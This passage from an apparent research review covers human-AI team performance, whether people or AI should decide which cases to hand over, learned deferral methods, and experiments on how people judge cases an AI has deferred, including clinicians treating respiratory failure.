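| Team against people alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people beat the AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat people | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the teams achieved complementarity when people were stronger than the AI, and fell well short of it when the AI was stronger. One of the pooled studies, by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, found both patterns with AIs that were right 73% of the time, one at spotting fake hotel reviews and the other at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

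Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the difference between the two groups of experiments comes from how complementarity is measured. The AI improved people's scores in both groups. Any improvement counted as complementarity where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, the improvement had to be larger than the gap between them.

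The average has not improved since. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, continually updated successor to the meta-analysis, puts the average difference between the team and the better party alone at −0.35, based on 171 results. Teams in individual experiments can still do much better. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made the final decision on a language model's stock orders scored about 10% higher than the better of the model alone and people alone.

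### Few of the experiments tested delegation

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. These people were receiving advice rather than delegating, so most of the evidence applies only indirectly to human delegation. Someone who delegates has to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the AI's answer and comparing it with their own, as they could if they were getting advice. Delegating well should therefore be harder than using advice well, although people who delegate can't overrule a correct AI on the cases they hand over.

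Only three of the 106 experiments fixed a division of labour in advance, and they supplied four of the 370 results. The average *g* of those four results was 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell a gain from a loss. The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) describes all three experiments. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient before it produced an assessment. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the edited summaries were worse than those people wrote alone. Only the third experiment divided the work case by case, and it tested inversion because the AI decided who handled each case.

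The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence on whether the person or the AI should choose who handles each case. Answering that question requires experiments in which people delegate cases.

### Information about the task and the AI

Fügener and colleagues' participants knew the AI's overall accuracy but not which photographs it was good at. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether more detailed information would help. They asked 240 people to judge whether US residents earned more than $50,000 a year, based on the residents' age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Each participant saw 12 cases and decided whether to delegate each one to the AI. Participants then classified all 12 themselves, so the researchers knew how they would have answered the delegated ones.

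A control group got no extra information. A second group could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. A third could look up how accurate the AI was for each attribute, and a fourth could look up both.

| Information | Change in team accuracy against the control group |
|---|---|
| About the task | +1.7 points (not significant) |
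| About the AI | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| About both | +7.2 points (p = 0.003) |

Spitzer and colleagues think people need both kinds of information because delegating well means comparing their own chance of being right with the AI's. The delegation rates fit this explanation. People who learned only about the AI delegated 1.8 more of the 12 cases than people who learned only about the task. Each kind of information alone seems to have made one party look better without showing people which cases that party should take.

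Delegating more cases can't account for the whole 7.2-point gain in the group with both kinds of information. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so more delegation could have helped, but this group delegated only about 0.7 more cases than the control group. Even if each of those had turned a wrong answer into a right one, accuracy would have risen by 0.7/12, or about six points. At least some of the gain must have come from choosing better cases to delegate or from answering the kept cases better. The information about incomes could have helped with the answers, although on its own it did little for the team. The gain is over uninformed delegation and doesn't show that the team beat the AI.

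### Learning from experience

People who use an AI for long enough might learn this information themselves. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each decided 30 times whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

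Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone starts out 70% confident in the AI and gives that belief as much weight as nine earlier observations. After seeing the AI make a mistake, they should lower their estimate by 0.7/10, or seven points, to 63%. A typical participant would have lowered it only to about 66.5%.

People also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher, even though the AI's accuracy on grammar has no bearing on its accuracy with pictures. People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. Biswas and colleagues say beliefs about the AI had the stronger influence, but in the model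 that includes both, the coefficients are 1.92 and −1.54, each with a standard error of about 0.3, so the two may be equally important.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most experiments give people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. The typical study was a single session of 30 questions without practice. Average *g* was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

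The studies behind these differences also differed in other ways, and none assigned feedback at random. Fügener and colleagues assigned it at random in both of their feedback experiments and found no measurable effect on delegation. However, their AI gave no explanations, so it is still unclear whether feedback helps people use explanations, as Berger and colleagues more specifically suggested.

### Trivia players who could mute the AI

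These delegation experiments all used online workers on unfamiliar tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in 24 competitive matches. The players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 before every round. At first, the teams knew only the AIs' nicknames.

In the part of the game that tested delegation, a moderator read out a series of clues, from hard to easy, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong one given too early lost five and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could not check an AI's answer before the AI gave it, but between questions they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. Muting is a coarse form of human delegation, because the team decides whether to use the AI on the remaining questions before seeing them.

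The researchers recorded 387 of these decisions and estimated how many points each team would have scored without muting. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AIs too readily and lost points the AIs would have earned.

The teams did this well even though they chose the best moment in only 9% of cases. They muted too late 73% of the time, usually after the AI had already given some wrong answers, and too early 18% of the time, by an average of almost ten questions out of 20. Muting a question or two late loses few points, so a sensible decision to mute can still work when the timing is imperfect. The timing figures should be treated with some caution, since the paper also reports that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible if those percentages are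 right.

In another part of the game, teams gave an answer, saw two AI answers and then settled on a final one. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have reached 77.6%. This is complementarity, but it came through advice, and the question writers had designed the questions to exploit the separate weaknesses of people and AI. The muting results are more relevant here, but they compare teams that muted an AI with how the same teams would have done without muting. They show that experts can learn when to stop relying on a poor AI, but not whether delegation beat the players or the AIs on their own.

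### People delegate whole categories of cases

A person can decide whether to delegate a case based only on what they can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this limit mathematically. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and the person has to treat them alike. They delegate a category if the AI's average error on it is lower than their own. The AI has different information, so it groups the same cases differently.

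Suppose that Ana, the insurance handler, now has to set the payout on damaged cars. She can phone the garage and find out whether a car is repairable or a write-off. The AI doesn't have that information, but it knows whether the parts for that model are cheap or expensive, which Ana does not. The four kinds of claim are equally common, and the correct payouts are:

| | Cheap parts | Expensive parts |
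|---|---|---|
| Repairable | €100 | €300 |
| Write-off | €900 | €900 |

Ana's categories are the rows and the AI's are the columns. On her own, Ana pays €900 for every write-off, which is always the right amount, and €200 for every repairable car, which is always wrong by €100.

If the insurer trains the AI to be as accurate as possible on all claims, the AI will learn to predict the average of each column, €500 for cheap parts and €600 for expensive ones. It will be off by €300 or €400 on every claim. Ana does better in both rows, so she never delegates a claim to the AI.

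Now suppose the insurer trains the AI on repairable cars only. It learns to pay €100 and €300, which is right for those cars but wrong by €800 or €600 for write-offs. Its average squared error over all claims, the measure Greenwood and colleagues use, is 250,000, twice the first AI's 125,000. But Ana delegates every repairable car to it and handles every write-off herself, so every payout is correct.

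The second AI makes a better teammate because it is good at the cases Ana will delegate. She delegates a claim only if the car is repairable, so the AI's mistakes on write-offs never matter, and her decision to delegate also carries information about the claim. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the AI that is most accurate on its own can be a worse teammate by an arbitrarily large margin.

Finding the best AI for a team is computationally hard in general, because the designer must search through possible sets of categories for the AI to specialise in. A practical shortcut is to release an AI, see which cases people delegate, retrain it on those and repeat. This often worked well in simulations, but it can stop improving the AI before finding the best one. It would fail at the first step for Ana, because she never delegates anything to the first AI.

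The model assumes that people know whether they or the AI is better in each category. Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that people would learn this slowly and might carry over a wrong impression from one category to another. Coarse categories could also help explain why people in the photograph experiment delegated the harder photographs at nearly the same rate regardless of difficulty. If those photographs all felt equally difficult, people had no basis for choosing among them.

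### How strong the case against human delegation is

There is good evidence that untrained people choose poorly when they delegate case by case to an AI they know little about. If the AI is also more accurate than they are, they often do worse than if they had delegated every case. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that people are generally bad at delegating, because the large meta-analysis is mostly about advice rather than delegation, and detailed information about a particular AI and experience with it both seem to help.

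Human delegation can even beat inversion when the person knows something that separates the cases the AI can solve from those it can't. If the AI went first on the damaged cars, it would have only the price of parts to go on. Cheap parts could mean a payout of €100 or €900, so it would pass every claim to Ana as uncertain, and she would do no better than she does alone. In the photograph experiment, people's lack of such private information favoured inversion.

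The drawback is that Ana has to look at every claim before delegating it. Delegating takes a person less effort when one decision can cover many cases, as with the trivia teams, or when a case's category is obvious at a glance.

In the photograph experiment, inversion outperformed human delegation by 13 points, but the people delegating knew only the AI's overall accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues gained 7.2 points by informing people. If that gain carried over to photographs, it would close about half of the gap.

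## An experiment in which the AI learned what its human partner was good at

The fixed threshold in the photograph experiment treated people as equally reliable on every photograph. With learned deferral, the AI also estimates the person's chance of being right on each case, and defers only if that chance is higher than its own. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested this method on 196 people in *Human-AI Collaboration*. Those who received the images the AI deferred were more accurate and more satisfied than those who received random ones. The researchers concluded that AI could take on more management responsibilities, but the results are much weaker evidence for that than for learned deferral.

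### The decision rule

In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learned deferral as an improvement on the fixed threshold. They imagined an AI that looks for melanoma and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. With a fixed threshold, it passes these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the AI should answer despite its uncertainty.

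For a case x, let c(x) be the AI's chance of being right and q(x) the person's. Let s(x) be 1 if the AI defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The team's expected error rate, or combined loss, is then

team loss = average over all cases of [(1 − s(x)) × (1 − c(x)) + s(x) × (1 − q(x))].

Only one of the two terms counts for any given case, so the AI minimises the loss by choosing the smaller one each time:

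defer if q(x) > c(x).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule is optimal when all errors are equally bad. If taking up the person's time also matters, the AI can subtract a penalty for it from q(x). The rule reduces to the fixed threshold when q(x) is the same for every case.

Cara, the insurance handler who did worse in a team with the AI than alone, shows how the two rules can differ. Suppose the AI can only sort claims into two groups, the 800 on which its confidence is at least 80% and the 200 on which it is lower.

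| Right answers | 800 high-confidence claims | 200 low-confidence claims | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 740 | 110 | 850 |
| Cara alone | 770 | 90 | 860 |
| Fixed threshold | 740 (AI decides) | 90 (Cara decides) | 830 |
| Learned deferral | 770 (Cara decides) | 110 (AI decides) | 880 |

With Cara, the fixed threshold gives each group of claims to whichever of the two, Cara or the AI, is worse at it. Learned deferral swaps the groups and achieves complementarity, but Cara then has to handle 800 claims instead of 200. Ben is less accurate than the AI on both groups, so under learned deferral the AI would keep every claim and score 850 instead of 830. With Ana, both rules assign the claims in the same way.

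### How the AI learns the rule

To learn q(x), the AI needs past cases for which the insurer has both the correct answer and the person's answer. The retina study by Raghu and colleagues trained one model to answer the question and another to predict whether a person would answer it correctly, then compared the two models' confidence. Hemmer and colleagues adopted this simple method.

Mozannar and Sontag point out that a model trained this way doesn't adapt to the person. It may spend its limited capacity on cases the person could have handled, like the AI that learned average payouts for all damaged cars when Ana only needed help with repairable ones. They instead train the model to answer and to defer at the same time, by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. The loss on each training case is

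−log p(correct answer) − m × log p(defer),

where m is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not, and the probabilities of all the options, including "defer", add up to 1. If the person was wrong, the model can reduce its loss only by giving the correct answer a higher probability. If the person was right, it can also do so by making "defer" more probable.

Mozannar and Sontag show that this leads to the right rule. If an answer has probability η of being correct, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of η/(1 + q) and "defer" a probability of q/(1 + q). The denominators are the same, so "defer" gets the highest probability exactly when q is larger than the η of the most likely answer, which is the AI's chance of being right.

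In practice, the AI may not be able to estimate q(x) well enough. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a deferral system has to identify where each party is better, and argue that it can't do this when the person uses information the system can't observe. The AI could learn from Ana's record that she does well on disputed repairs, but not which of her calls to a garage will reveal something useful. Her private information is a good reason to involve her, but it also makes it harder for the AI to decide when to do so.

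### The experiment with distorted images

Hemmer and colleagues used 1,200 ImageNet images of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, boats and airplanes, with visual noise added to make them harder for both people and the AI. The AI learned from 60% of the images, using the correct label and one earlier worker's answer for each. They set aside 20%, or 240 images, for the test.

They recruited 210 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 196 after checking for attention and missing data. Participants received $1.50 for about ten minutes of work, and each labelled 20 test images without learning whether they were right. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

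- The control group labelled images drawn at random from the whole test set.
- The notice group labelled images drawn from those the AI had deferred. The researchers told them that the AI would decide which images to pass on, and also showed them five images that it had already labelled.
- The hidden group labelled images from the same deferred set but received the same instructions as the control group.

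Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and their confidence in their ability to do the task (self-efficacy) from 1 to 7.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (random images) | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |
| Deferred images, with notice | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Deferred images, without notice | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |

Both deferral groups scored significantly higher than the control group on all three measures. They did not differ significantly from each other on any of them.

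The AI was right on 75.8% of the whole test set but only 60% of the deferred images. Combining its answers on the kept images with the notice group's answers on the deferred ones gives a team accuracy of 80.0%. This is complementarity, since the team beats the AI alone by about four points and people alone by about 13. Unlike the participants in Fügener and colleagues' experiment, these people actually worked on deferred images, and about half of the deferral participants knew it.

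The accuracy identity implies that the AI deferred about 17% of the images, since

d = (0.800 − 0.758) / (0.845 − 0.60) ≈ 0.17.

That is roughly 40 of the 240. The AI was right on only about 79% of the other 200, so it made about 40 mistakes that nobody would have had a chance to correct, compared with one in the earlier photograph experiment.

### The AI had picked images that people find easy

The control group's images came from the whole test set, so its 67.1% is an average over deferred and kept images. If the groups were equally skilled, people would have been right on about 64% of the images the AI kept, compared with 84% of those it deferred. Fügener and colleagues' experiment showed the opposite pattern, because their AI deferred photographs that were hard for it, regardless of whether people would find them hard too.

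Participants in the hidden group didn't know about the deferral and received the same instructions as the control group, but they scored almost 17 points higher. The selection of images was therefore enough to produce the higher accuracy. Hemmer and colleagues also attribute the improvement to the changed mix of images rather than to people knowing that an AI had chosen them.

The same person would probably score about 84% on these images whoever had selected them, so it would be misleading to say that deferral made people better at labelling. A run of easy images might encourage people and so raise their accuracy a little. Each control participant would have seen three or four of the deferred images by chance, so comparing the control and hidden groups' accuracy on those images would show whether this happened.

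### Whether confidence explains the results

Hemmer and colleagues argue that deferral raised people's self-efficacy, which in turn improved their accuracy and satisfaction. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates the effect of deferral with and without self-efficacy in the model. If the effect is smaller when self-efficacy is included, the difference may be the part that works through self-efficacy.

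People in the notice group got 3.44 more images right out of 20 than the control group, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Self-efficacy explained only 0.47 of those images, or about a seventh of the gain. It explained nearly all of the effect on satisfaction, which fell from 0.34 points to 0.05 after controlling for self-efficacy.

The analysis can't show whether self-efficacy or accuracy came first. Participants answered the self-efficacy questions after labelling the images. By then, those in the deferral groups had recognised about 17 out of 20 and those in the control group about 13. Nobody told them their scores, but they could presumably sense how easily they had recognised the objects. Easy images could have made them both accurate and confident, without the confidence improving their accuracy.

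The link with satisfaction has a similar problem, because one of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied people were with their own performance. People who think they are good at a task are likely to give high answers to both that question and the confidence questions. A stronger test would give everyone the same images and raise only some people's confidence beforehand.

### Whether this was management

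The AI in this experiment did one of a manager's tasks, assigning work. It did this well in that people received images they could label. But no group received the same images from a human manager or chose its own, so the experiment can't show that people work better under an AI manager.

The experiment also found that notice made no difference, but it was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. With around 65 people per group, the difference in satisfaction between the notice and hidden groups has a margin of error of about 0.24 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a drop of 0.2 points from knowing about the AI, which is two thirds of the benefit from easier images. For accuracy, the margin is about four points. In other experiments, telling people about a deferral did change their decisions.

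People may also react differently when the work matters to them. Participants spent ten minutes on a task they would probably never do again, and mislabelling a boat had no consequences. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge that employees who find their work meaningful might resent an AI that takes some of it away, and that some people prefer challenging cases to easy ones. For example, a radiologist might become more accurate but less satisfied if an AI handled all the interesting scans.

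The satisfaction result also depends on the deferral rule. An AI with a fixed threshold may give people cases they find unusually hard, as it did in the earlier photograph experiment. If easy images made Hemmer and colleagues' participants more satisfied, hard ones could make people less satisfied. So the result is evidence about learned deferral rather than inversion in general. It may apply only to versions of learned deferral that give people cases they find easy.

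### Later tests with real people

*Too Much of the Same* found that people were less accurate when most of the cases deferred to them belonged to the same class. Participants classified galaxies as smooth or not smooth, and were right 75% of the time when the two classes were balanced but only about 65% when nine in ten images belonged to one class.

This matters because learned deferral can itself produce a lopsided set of cases. The same researchers trained three deferral methods, including the one Hemmer and colleagues used, on chest X-rays of which about 3% showed a collapsed lung. When the AI deferred a tenth of the X-rays, it passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The AI estimates a person's accuracy from old answers to an ordinary mix of cases, but deferring changes the mix and can make the estimate wrong. Hemmer and colleagues' original images were evenly divided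 among 16 classes, which probably reduced this problem.

Their AI also learned from the answers of 145 other workers rather than those of the participants, so it learned which images people in general can recognise. Madras and colleagues expected pooling people's answers to work where people share strengths and weaknesses, as they probably do with pictures of bears and boats. It would work less well for Ana and Ben, who have the same overall accuracy but are good at judging different claims.

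*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* tested software called Modiste with 80 people. Modiste learned during use which kind of help, such as a language model's output or a consensus of experts, suited each person. The person still made the decision, so this was advice rather than inversion, but a similar method could in principle learn which cases to give to which person.

### Several workers with different skills

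An insurer with several handlers has to decide which handler should get a claim, as well as whether to give it to a person or the AI. If it sends each claim to whoever is most likely to be right, the best handler may get far too many. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes this as a common problem, in which a few experts receive most of the cases.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) derives the best rule for assigning cases when each worker, human or AI, can take only a fixed share of them. Each worker has a "shadow price", which rises with demand for their time. The rule subtracts this price from each worker's chance of being right on a case, then assigns the case to the worker with the highest result.

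Suppose that Ana is right on 85% of theft claims and 80% of flood claims, while Cara is right on 80% and 60%. There are equally many claims of each type, and each handler can take half of the total. Ana is better than Cara at both types, and she is better at theft than at flood. But suppose we subtract ten points from Ana's accuracy to account for the limit on her time, and nothing from Cara's. Ana then scores 75 to Cara's 80 on theft, and 70 to Cara's 60 on flood. Ana therefore gets the flood claims, and the pair is right 80% of the time, compared with 72.5% if they swapped.

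The system must first find out what each worker is good at. Standard training methods require every worker's answer to every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce this requirement by collecting only some of the answers. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (2025) adds that a system trained on one team is hard to reuse when the team changes. Wu and colleagues avoid a separate training phase by updating their estimates as the results of assigned cases come in. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, use similar feedback for a pool of experts who come and go and whose accuracy may change over time.

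### When a worker's skill changes

People's accuracy can change within hours. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their own system replaces q(x) with the person's chance of being right at that moment. It learns how accuracy typically changes over a session and adjusts its estimate using the person's recent results.

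The researchers tested the system on images with simulated workers whose accuracy followed that of three real people. Compared with learned deferral that ignored time, it raised team accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, since withholding the recent results lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The three people had labelled the images without AI, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to a system that gave them less work whenever their accuracy dropped.

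Deferral can also cause the change if deferred cases tire people, as *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* assumes. A good system must then sometimes keep a case that the person would handle slightly better than the AI, so that they are still fresh for one they would handle much better.

Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use the record of someone's accuracy to monitor them, which would also raise legal questions. Another problem is that the system records a person's results only on deferred cases, so if it rarely defers to someone after their accuracy drops, it can't detect a recovery. The researchers suggest passing that person an occasional case to check.

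Over months or years, the larger risk is that people lose skills they no longer use. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a worker who learns partly by watching the AI succeed and partly by taking over when it fails. If the AI succeeds with probability π, the worker's learning depends on π × (1 − π), which is largest when the AI succeeds half the time. Improving the AI from 90% to 99% reliability cuts this product from 0.09 to about 0.01. The worker then takes over less often but is less prepared to do so. The model is theoretical, and its exact formula is an assumption.

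Learned deferral could make the problem worse by giving people only the cases they are already good at. If a new handler is right on 60% of flood claims and the AI on 70%, the AI will keep every flood claim. The handler gets no practice, and the insurer gets no new evidence of whether the handler has improved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes tracking junior workers' progress and assigning them tasks at the edge of their ability. Under that policy, the insurer would give the new handler some flood claims and accept a few more errors at first so that the handler could improve.

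## How people decide when told that the AI has deferred

Some estimates of inversion, like the one from the photograph experiment, are based on people's unaided answers. They assume that people judge a deferred case as they would if there were no AI. Two experiments cast doubt on this assumption. People sorting wildlife photographs became slightly more accurate when a message told them that the AI had deferred. Hospital clinicians who saw a similar message left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated.

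### Wildlife photographs

Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take far more pictures than conservation workers can look through, and about seven in ten contain no animal. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues used an AI that gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. The AI defers when the score is in a middle range, which the researchers set to defer about 1% of pictures. They estimated that a person would then spend about three hours a month reviewing pictures instead of 302. In a test on about 150,000 pictures, the AI was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of the 1,297 it deferred.

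For the experiment, 198 people recruited online each looked at 80 deferred pictures and judged whether an animal was present. The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half. They had already told participants about the AI and given them ten practice pictures with its predictions, nine of them correct. Each participant then saw 20 pictures under each of four conditions:

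| Message shown with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both notice and prediction | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are derived from combined averages in the paper. People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Their accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with no message (p < 0.001). Across all the conditions, telling people that the AI had deferred raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and showing them the prediction lowered it by 2.4.

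Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate because they and the AI tended to find the same pictures difficult. Without a prediction, people were right on about 66% of the pictures that the AI got right, but only about half of those it got wrong. They were also more likely to follow the AI when they were unsure. Correct predictions therefore often matched what people already thought, while wrong ones often appeared when people were easy to mislead. When people were not told that the AI had deferred, correct predictions raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7.

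These two figures give a rough break-even point. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the deferred pictures, showing its predictions helps only when

5.1 × p > 8.7 × (1 − p),

which means that *p* must be above 63%. The AI's actual accuracy on deferred pictures was 57.7%, so it would have been better to hide its predictions even without the artificial half-and-half mix. The break-even point would differ for other tasks.

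Bondi and colleagues believe that notice helped because people inferred that the pictures were hard and concentrated more. They did not record how long people spent on each picture, so this is a conjecture. People may instead have taken less care when there was no notice. They did not know that the AI had deferred all 80 pictures, and they may have assumed that a picture without notice was easy. No group worked without hearing about the AI, so the experiment can't show whether notice makes people more accurate than they would be on their own. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, notice made no difference.

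Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when told that the AI had deferred, but their results otherwise differed from those of the online participants. Bondi and colleagues warn that their findings probably won't hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise.

### Clinicians treating respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied a harder decision in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians from nine US states written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. Its common causes, with their standard treatments, include pneumonia (antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD (steroids). A patient can have any combination of these conditions or none, so each case required three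 separate decisions.

Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly split the clinicians into two groups. One group of 125 saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for all three conditions. The other group of 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced the score for some conditions. Before starting, this second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

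The software used the true diagnoses, which at least four physicians had established from each patient's records, to choose which scores to withhold. It withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real AI could not choose this well, because it would have to know the diagnosis already. Jabbour and colleagues designed the software this way to separate clinicians' reactions to a deferral from the AI's skill at choosing what to defer.

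The software could withhold 28 of the 135 predictions. Those 28 concerned 23 patients, and the clinicians still saw the other 41 predictions about those patients. A clinician might see a high score for heart failure and a low one for COPD, but only the deferral message for pneumonia. The clinicians also made every treatment decision themselves, even when they saw a score. The software was therefore giving advice, and the set-up resembled inversion only where it withheld a prediction.

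For the 28 selected predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |

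The wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them recovered five points, and the remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. Withholding also eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 42% of the needed ones, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI (p < 0.05). Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in this illness.

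There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. Diagnostic accuracy, the main preregistered outcome, recovered almost completely. Clinicians missed more diagnoses after a deferral, but the increase was not significant.

The other reason is that the cases without AI always came first. If clinicians became less inclined to treat as the survey went on, missed treatments would have risen in both groups whether or not the AI deferred, and the two groups' rates were almost the same. Clinicians did not miss more treatments on the conditions where both groups saw the AI's mostly correct scores. This counts against a general decline in willingness to treat, although the correct scores could have hidden one. A third group that handled all nine cases without AI would have shown whether there was such a decline.

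### Who missed more treatments

Most of the increase came from the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice. They missed 30% of needed treatments without AI and 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had used one, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%, and their overall treatment accuracy returned to its original 61%.

Length of training mattered less for missed treatments. The rate of missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by ten among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose training is shorter. However, wrong predictions lowered accuracy more in the shorter-trained group, by 18 points compared with ten for physicians.

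Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because the groups were too small. The clinicians with experience of such tools were also older and more likely to be men and to be physicians, so something other than experience could explain why they coped better. If experience is the reason, missed cases should be more common soon after an employer introduces a deferral system than later.

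### Why silence might look like "nothing wrong"

Jabbour and colleagues offer two conjectures to explain the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily as the cause of the patient's illness. A clinician who saw a high score for heart failure might have felt that it explained the symptoms and given less thought to pneumonia.

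The results only partly fit the idea that clinicians treated "the model defers to you" like "unlikely". When a patient had the condition, a wrong prediction was a low score, and clinicians missed about as many treatments after a deferral as when they saw the wrong predictions, which fits the idea. But they should then also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI, and they gave about the same number. Their diagnoses fit better, because they diagnosed absent conditions less often after a deferral than without AI (21% against 28%), though this difference was not significant.

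Studies of cancer detection show more clearly that people can relax when a computer raises no alarm. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested 152 untrained people who looked for simulated cancers in breast X-rays. The computer failed to flag ten of the 30 cancers. In two of the four experiments it showed nothing on images it did not flag, and in the other two it labelled them "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Overall, people missed more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones, and the difference was larger when every image carried a message. An explicit all-clear therefore seems to mislead people more than no message does. The evidence on showing no message is less consistent, because in one of those two experiments people missed more of the flagged cancers. None of the experiments included people working without the computer.

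Two studies compared professionals' performance with and without AI. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers detected these cancers 46% of the time without the software and 21% with it, according to *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023). In their own pilot study, Bernstein and colleagues had the supposed AI label four chest X-rays with lung cancer "Normal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 21% and 33% with it. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the exact figures are uncertain.

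In all of these studies, an unmarked or "normal" image meant that the computer had found nothing, which is some evidence that nothing is there. A deferral means that the AI can't tell whether anything is there. Confusing the two doesn't seem to explain the missed treatments. People used to software that raises alarms should be the most likely to treat a deferral as an all-clear, but the clinicians who had used decision-support tools were the least affected.

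People had less opportunity to make this kind of mistake with the wildlife pictures, because each picture came with only one question and a deferral left it entirely open. The clinicians had other scores for the same patient, which offered another explanation for the symptoms. This may be why telling people about the deferral helped in one experiment and not in the other, but the tasks, participants and wording also differed.

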